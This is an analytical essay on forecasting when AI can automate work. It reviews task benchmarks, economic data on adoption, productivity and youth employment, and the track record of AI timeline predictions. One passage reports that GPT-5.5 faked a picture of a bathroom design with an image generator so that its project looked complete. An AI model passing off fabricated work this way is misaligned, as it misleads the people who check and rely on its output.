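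All three trials give AI the information it needs and little else. Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law where the relevant documents are hidden among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. These tasks take people only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Part of the gap exists because the creators of APEX-Agents revised its tasks to be hard for AI. But GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing.

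AI's measured success rate depends on the standard for acceptance. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its GDPval comparisons, but when new experts reviewed a sample of these losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but not as good as the professional's work, and in some cases the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. Accepting everything not rated bad or catastrophic would raise GPT-5's success rate from 39% to about 82%. In *Crashing Waves*, raising the standard from "sufficient" to "better than average" cuts the success rate from 60% to 27%.

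Giving partial credit has a similar effect. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77% of the available points but passed only 46% of the tasks. The share of points is useful to an employer who can finish the work cheaply, but it overstates how often the AI can do the whole job.

### Ten steps in a row

A job usually consists of several tasks that depend on each other. Suppose settling a disputed insurance claim takes ten steps, from reading the policy to writing to the customer, and AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, AI settles about 60% of claims correctly (0.95^10).

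Checking and retrying can change that result. In the table, someone checks each step and lets AI try once more after finding a mistake.

| What happens after a mistake | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices it | 95% | 60% |
| The checker notices 80% of mistakes, and 20% of retries work | 95.8% | 65% |
| The checker notices 80% of mistakes, and 95% of retries work | 98.8% | 89% |
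| The checker notices every mistake, and 95% of retries work | 99.75% | 98% |

Retrying works well if AI made a slip, but if it lacks a document or misunderstands the policy, it will probably fail again for the same reason. Mistakes with a common cause also tend to occur on the same claims. In the extreme case, AI would get all ten steps right on 95% of claims and all ten wrong on the rest, so it would settle 95% of claims correctly without checking.

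Real results fall between these extremes. If the failure rate were constant, as in Ord's model, an AI that completed 60% of tasks lasting an hour and a half would complete only 0.6% of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues found that the success rate fell by less than seven percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. But their AI wrote a single short answer, so it had little chance to compound its own mistakes. The analyst firm Signal65 estimates that if a model's success rate on single jobs is 98.6%, it will get through roughly nine in ten IT workflows made up of five steps. Multiplying the success rates would give 93%, but the estimate is lower because the workflows also need extra steps to retrieve information.

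AI can do some of the checking. The Center for AI Safety found that adding an AI critic improved its agents' work, but the critic can't yet replace a person. The center also built an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge approved every acceptable project, about two-thirds of the work it approved wasn't good enough. In one case GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could have discovered this only by opening the 3D model.

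Human checking is more reliable but takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens when a professional lets AI try once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

Here w is AI's success rate. The professional needed 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to check one. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but with its success rate of 39%, the expected time for a professional using it is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without it. Using AI wastes time if its success rate is below about 28%. At 74%, the professional would work about 1.85 times as fast. Even an AI that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Professionals would probably check faster with practice,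 but a large share of the labour can't disappear until they check less often.

### Work the trials leave out

Physical work is the largest omission from these trials. In *Crashing Waves*, AI succeeded more often in installation, maintenance and repair (69%) than in law (50%), but the repair tasks were limited to writing a worker might do, such as instructions or a report, and didn't include the repairs themselves.

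Much office work also depends on context that nobody writes down. A claims handler knows which garage tends to inflate its bills and which exceptions her manager will approve. GDPval excludes tasks that rely heavily on such knowledge, and tasks that use personal data or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects where the freelancer has to talk to the client, so it doesn't test whether AI can find out that a client wants something different from what the brief describes.

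No one is held responsible for the result in any of these trials. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions on GDPval as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or recommended fraud. That is almost 2% of all its work. At that rate, an insurer that handles 10,000 claims would have about 180 such cases, and the time calculation above doesn't include their cost. The researchers didn't measure how often professionals make equally bad mistakes, so these results can't show whether AI would be riskier than a professional.

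Other tasks exist only because people work together, such as dividing up claims, training a new colleague or explaining a case to the person who takes it over. The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that require a team, and the other trials contain few tasks that involve real colleagues. If AI is bad at this work, the trials overstate how much of a job it could do. But if AI settled most of the claims, fewer people would need to divide them up or hand them over, so part of this work would disappear even if AI never learned to do it.

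## What the economy shows so far

By mid-2026, about a fifth of American firms used AI. Software developers were writing far more code than before, but output of finished software had grown much less. Employment had lagged mainly among young workers in some occupations. These figures measure how businesses have used AI, which may lag well behind what it could do for them.

### How many firms use it

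The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employ 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI ranged from 17% to 20% from December to early May. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole, about what firms had predicted six months earlier.

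Older figures aren't comparable because the survey question changed. Until November 2025 it covered AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has covered AI used in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the employment-weighted share at 11% and falling. Most of the jump to 32% within a few months must come from the new wording.

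Surveys of other groups find much higher rates of AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but the executives themselves used it for only about 1.5 hours a week, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). About nine in ten of the firms reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

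How much people use AI matters more to these forecasts than how many have tried it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks (a hypothetical figure), it would save about 1.4% of all working time, which is small enough that national statistics could easily miss it.

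### From more code to more software

Programmers adopted AI early, so its effect on output should appear in software before elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double productivity within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

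AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with experience. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. Two stricter comparisons gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically secure. Both probably understate an effect that grows over time.

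The extra code overloaded the reviewers. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, so quality probably didn't collapse, but that measure misses faults nobody has found yet.

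In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | After adopting all three tools |
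|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to bottlenecks, the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code and later human work start with equal weight (an invented split), the relationship is:

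output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also complete more of the later work.

These results make it risky to infer progress from the amount of code. In Kwa's calculation for Anthropic, 17.3x growth in code would mean only 2.6x growth in research output if output grows with the cube root of code. The number of releases grew only 1.3x, although each release may contain more than it used to.

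Customers haven't clearly benefited yet either. Developers have released more new applications since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves.

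### Young workers and the rival explanation

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could affect. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Even in the most exposed fifth, it rose by about 4%.

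Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Older workers had no comparable gap.

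This gap is serious for people starting a career but small compared with the automation whose timing forecasters are trying to predict. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of those jobs were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would make up only about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

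Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired less.

The jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring that others blame on AI, because managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners at a distance. They analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained,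 but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. AI can't have started that decline, but it could have prolonged it. Lambert and Schindler also cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

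Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| Remote work, graduates and interest rates | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

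Remote work explains little of this shortfall, although adjusting for it removes most of AI's apparent effect in Lambert and Schindler's data. One study counts young people in work, while the other measures the junior share of new hires, with data only up to 2025. Education is a larger problem because AI affects graduate jobs most, so adjusting for education could remove a false effect or hide a real one.

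Ranking occupations by their exposure to AI is another source of error. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, notes that two older exposure indices have a correlation of only 0.31, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns with several alternative measures. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed. That implies another cause, but AI could still be making things worse for graduates. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody has yet isolated how much.

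Surveys of employers can miss reduced hiring, because an owner who never filled a vacancy might truthfully report that the workforce hadn't changed. In August 2026, 84% of small-business owners who used AI in a Goldman Sachs programme reported no change in their workforce, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 26% of small firms surveyed had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. Skipped hires were roughly four times as common as layoffs. Neither survey represents all small firms.

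### The case for slow effects

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can improve a model quickly, but companies have to build useful products with it, and their customers have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, forecasts of AI's abilities are of little use for predicting when jobs will disappear.

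The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. His calculation was roughly:

productivity gain = tasks AI can affect × share worth automating × cost saving

The gain is about 0.66% over the decade if AI can affect 20% of tasks, 23% of those are worth automating and the saving is 14.4%. The method is simple, and the result depends almost entirely on these inputs, which came from early studies of AI. With invented inputs of 50%, 50% and 30%, the gain would be 7.5%, more than eleven times as large.

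*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examines why firms might automate only part of a task. Under scaling laws, each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, while less human work remains to be saved. In an invented example, an insurer pays $100,000 a year for people to assess photographs of damaged cars. AI that does half the work costs $2,000 a year, and that cost quadruples each time the work left for people is halved.

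| Share of work AI does | Cost of AI | Cost of remaining labour | Total for one insurer | Total each if 100 insurers share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 | $50,020 |
| 75% | $8,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 | $25,080 |
| 87.5% | $32,000 | $12,500 | $44,500 | $12,820 |
| 93.75% | $128,000 | $6,250 | $134,250 | $7,530 |
| 96.9% | $512,000 | $3,125 | $515,125 | $8,245 |

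An insurer that pays for its own system should stop at 75%. If a hundred insurers share the cost, they should stop at about 94%.

Li and colleagues applied their version of this calculation to 420 visual tasks. When each firm develops its own system, only about 11% of the work that computer vision could affect, measured by pay, is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if the whole economy uses the same system. Companies that sell general-purpose language models already spread their costs over millions of customers, so 11% is probably too low an estimate for those models.

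Li and colleagues consider partial automation a common long-run outcome, but the human share of the work can still become very small. In the example, a hundredfold fall in the cost of AI would reduce the work left for people at one insurer from a quarter to a sixteenth, the same effect as sharing the system. If the cost fell 3x a year, this would take just over four years.

### The case for faster effects

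Customers' spending on AI is already growing rapidly. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Managers had set a target, so some of this spending may reflect pressure to meet it, but a company would be unlikely to spend twenty times as much on a tool that didn't help.

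AI revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, a hundred times current revenue. AI is worth more than its revenue, because customers normally buy something only if they value it above its price. But current revenue would imply automation on that scale only if customers were getting $100 of value for every dollar they spend.

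Agents might also need less reorganisation than earlier technologies. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an agent can use the programs and files that employees already have. The company in the study by He and colleagues reached its target in ten months, while electrification took decades. But its reviewers still had to change how they worked, and a software company with modern tools is an unusually easy place to introduce agents.

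Economic growth could also stay fairly ordinary early in automation. If Amdahl's law holds for the whole economy, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Spread over five years, that 11% gain would add only about two percentage points to annual growth.

Two extra percentage points of growth a year would still be noticeable, so the absence of any large effect on output is evidence that AI hasn't automated a tenth of all work. The growth models predict faster growth before most tasks are automated. In GATE, even with obstacles added, the economy grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. If AI did nearly half of all work and growth stayed at 3%, that would be strong evidence against those models.

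### Slow adoption or weaker AI?

Ordinary growth and employment could mean that firms are slow to use capable AI, or that AI is less capable than its test scores suggest. National averages are consistent with both explanations, so results from firms that have already made serious efforts to use AI are more informative.

| What to observe | If capable AI is spreading slowly | If AI is less capable than tests suggest |
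|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI | Finished output per worker keeps rising | Output levels off while AI use keeps rising |
| New firms without old systems | They need far fewer staff than established rivals | They soon hire people for the same jobs |
| Firms that reduce human checking | Serious errors stay rare | Errors increase and people return to checking |
| Firms that keep using the same model | Gains continue as they reorganise | Further gains require a better model |

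The results of He and colleagues fit parts of both explanations. Developers' gains grew with experience, as they would if people were still learning to use capable tools. But better models also came out during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate their effect from that of practice. AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Slow adoption doesn't easily explain that difference, because both kinds of code belonged to the same company, with the same tools and target. A more likely reason is that AI struggles with old code, whose design may be known only to the people who maintain it.

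Bottlenecks are ambiguous for the same reason. Firms may insist on human review out of habit or for legal reasons, even where AI no longer needs it. But if people have to review code because AI makes mistakes it can't find, the technology itself causes the delay. An experiment could distinguish these cases by having AI alone review a random sample of code changes and counting serious faults over the following year.

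The same company also provides a rough test of Davidson's definition, which is based on what AI could do within a year if an organisation made it a priority. After ten months of strong management support and unlimited access to the tools, AI had raised the number of pull requests each developer produced by about 46%, according to the main estimate by He and colleagues. That means each pull request took roughly a third less time, before counting the extra work of review. By that measure, the AI of April 2026 helped developers substantially but was still far from able to replace them, even at a company unusually well placed to use it.

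## How past predictions have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will be able to do a large share of human work, because it hasn't happened and the dates that current models give are still in the future. But forecasters have also made shorter-term predictions whose dates have passed, about benchmark results, AI companies' revenue and the inputs to their own models. The biological anchors report, for example, was nearly right about spending on training but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

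A forecaster's good score on such questions is some evidence about the date, because someone who misjudges how fast AI improves will probably misjudge when it becomes good enough. But the score doesn't show how good AI has to be to do a job. Someone could correctly predict AI's results on a test about insurance policies five years running and still be decades wrong about when AI could do a claims handler's job.

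### The scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gives figures and dates for every few months. Its authors grade it by comparing its speed with the world's:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a point ÷ time the world takes to reach it

As a hypothetical example, if the scenario has AI reaching a benchmark score after six months and AI actually takes eight, the pace is 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports an overall pace of about 65% for 2025. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%.

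Both figures depend on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75%, while averaging by category to keep computing power from dominating gave 58% to 66%. Some older predictions about benchmarks and compute were dropped in August, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that AI sped up.

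The scenario's most accurate predictions were about the technology. It predicted that coding automation would arrive in early 2026 and that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by about six months. The actual gap was about seven months. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

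Most of the clear misses concern people and institutions. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, but this doesn't seem to have happened. The leading American companies haven't reached the predicted level of security, which would keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The largest error was about public concern, which did not increase in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. They now wonder whether they should have picked a different measure. AI seems more prominent than it was, but choosing a new measure after seeing the result would make any prediction easier to defend.

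The scenario's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research also looked badly wrong at first. In the first grading, the authors estimated that the speed-up was 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Yet in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Acceleration may have jumped in between, but estimates of it are also so unreliable that it can look far behind the scenario or well ahead of it, depending on whose estimate the grader uses.

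The self-grading of AI 2027 doesn't seem generous, even though its authors chose the measures and estimated the unclear ones. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, progress was at roughly 83% of the predicted pace, well above the authors' own figure for the year.

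Narrative predictions are harder to score than numerical ones. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who contributed to the original timelines work, lists real events that resemble the AI 2027 scenario. In one close match, the scenario's AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch also makes a looser comparison between an AI company in the scenario sidelining individual employees who sympathise with AI safety and the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge blocked. Readers looking for parallels will find some in almost any detailed story, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right.

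Naam compares the scenario with work inside AI companies and finds it far less accurate. He calculates that it overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete at 80% reliability by a factor of more than 100. The scenario's benchmark forecast used METR's definition of task length and came with a warning that real work might be harder, so this gap doesn't make that forecast wrong. The gap still matters for the date, because closing it would take more than two years if task length doubled every four months.

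### What panels and surveys expected

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Question | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
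| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
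| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the starting scores changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known result was 66.3%. After that result was corrected to 72.6%, the forecast was nearly 13 points too low.

Revenue was the most surprising result. It grew 4.8-fold, while many people expected it to double or triple. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even with the more accurate figure of $6.4 billion, those people would have forecast $19 billion at most.

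The respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 30% in biological and similar weapons, and 65% in autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and average the squares. The result here is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

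The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his October 2026 article scores his own answers and other people's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
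| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most people), 6 hours (Todd) | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most people) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters), $225 billion (Todd) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

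These figures agree with other sources where they overlap. Epoch AI also reports a FrontierMath score of about 40% at the end of 2025, and Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Todd suspects his revenue forecast was too high, but it may not have been. Epoch AI's figure for total revenue in December 2025 is $30.4 billion, and revenue more than tripled over the next seven months. At that rate, it would reach about $230 billion by the end of 2026.

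But Todd's headline claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad. The AI Digest's respondents predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly. Months later, the panel's members predicted a lower score, even though their forecast was for a date a year further away. The misses in Todd's table also aren't independent. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did that would have been too low on almost every benchmark for the same reason.

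Forecasters in earlier contests also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model reached about 50%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

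AI researchers haven't done better. The research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Checking the proof could take years, so a strict scorer would leave the question open. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

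Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. This was easy to predict, because both those who expected AI to automate most work in 2029 and those who expected it in 2070 could have made the same prediction.

### Predictions that came too early

Earlier forecasters mostly made the opposite mistake and expected AI too soon. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Moravec's date of 2010 has also passed.

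More recently, leaders of AI companies have missed dates they predicted. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. His prediction is hard to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant, and he later argued that it had come true inside Anthropic.

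Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that whatever they expect within six months will take six to 18 months. That is a small error for a new product, but if their longer forecasts are off by the same factor, something they expect in three years could take nine.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores and revenue, which they can measure along the way, and overestimated how soon machines would match people at everything. Moving every forecast date earlier to correct the first error may therefore make the second worse.

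### A good score and a good date

The AI Digest survey provides a small direct test of whether near-term accuracy helps in judging forecasts of the date. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, with the later group slightly but not significantly ahead, so a year of benchmark results gave no reason to prefer either group's dates.

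People who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence) was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards automating work. RE-Bench is supposed to measure skill at AI research, but its tasks give quick feedback and involve little code, unlike a real research project with millions of lines of code.

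AI revenue is better evidence of usefulness than benchmark scores are, because customers pay only for what they find useful. It grew faster than even the AI Digest's respondents expected, which is evidence that AI is becoming more useful as well as more impressive. But a company may pay for a tool that helps its staff even if the tool can't replace any of them.

### How the dates moved

The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median dates, taken from AI Futures Project and its later updates. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. AC stands for Automated Coder, SAR for Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

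| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
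| August 2026 | SAR | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The August and November dates assume no deliberate slowdown.

Other forecasters give later dates, often for harder milestones. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

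| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| FutureSearch, April 2026 | Superhuman coder | 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts on the institute's panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

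The dates in the last two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, they give AGI about a 40% chance by then, so their unconditional median is later than 2050. But the experts' forecasts on the panel's benchmark questions were mostly too low, which suggests that their date may be too late.

### Proper updating or weak models?

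Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself. AI Futures Project had said that it would move its dates in both directions, and it did. But there is a mathematical limit to how much a forecaster should change their mind without learning anything. If p is the probability of an event, p × (1 − p) measures the uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer arrives. For someone who updates correctly:

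average total of squared changes in p = average fall in p × (1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028 at 40%, then 15%, then 25%, then 55% (invented figures). The squared changes add up to 0.16, but the uncertainty hardly changes, going from 0.24 to 0.25. On average, good forecasters don't revise their estimates this much without becoming more certain, although some will by chance.

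Lifland's median forecast for TED-AI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. He attributes the change to corrections in his model, results from the model that replaced it, and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. Only METR's finding was new evidence about AI. If correcting a model moves its forecast by years, the earlier forecast deserved less confidence than it got.

In April 2026 both men responded to new measurements by shortening their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, but he did this because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and no measurement shows which threshold is right. Reaching the lower threshold takes 1.6 fewer doublings, which shortens his forecast by about six months at his new rate of four months per doubling.

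The November revision was larger. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, according to a chart he published with colleagues. That implies roughly 20% by the end of 2027, and less for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to meet a higher standard. By November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Going from 20% to 50% raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so to justify the revision, the new evidence had to be at least four times as likely if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027 as if it isn't.

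METR's report may be strong, but few people can tell. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the people most alarmed by the report, as wanting much more and better concrete evidence. The article notes that the people raising the alarm belong to a small circle, so the fact that several of them changed their minds in the same fortnight is weaker evidence than it would be if they were strangers.

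In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says he thinks many forecasters were correcting their failure to update sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. If he is right, their previous dates were too late given the evidence they already had. He also thinks some of them have now overreacted, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

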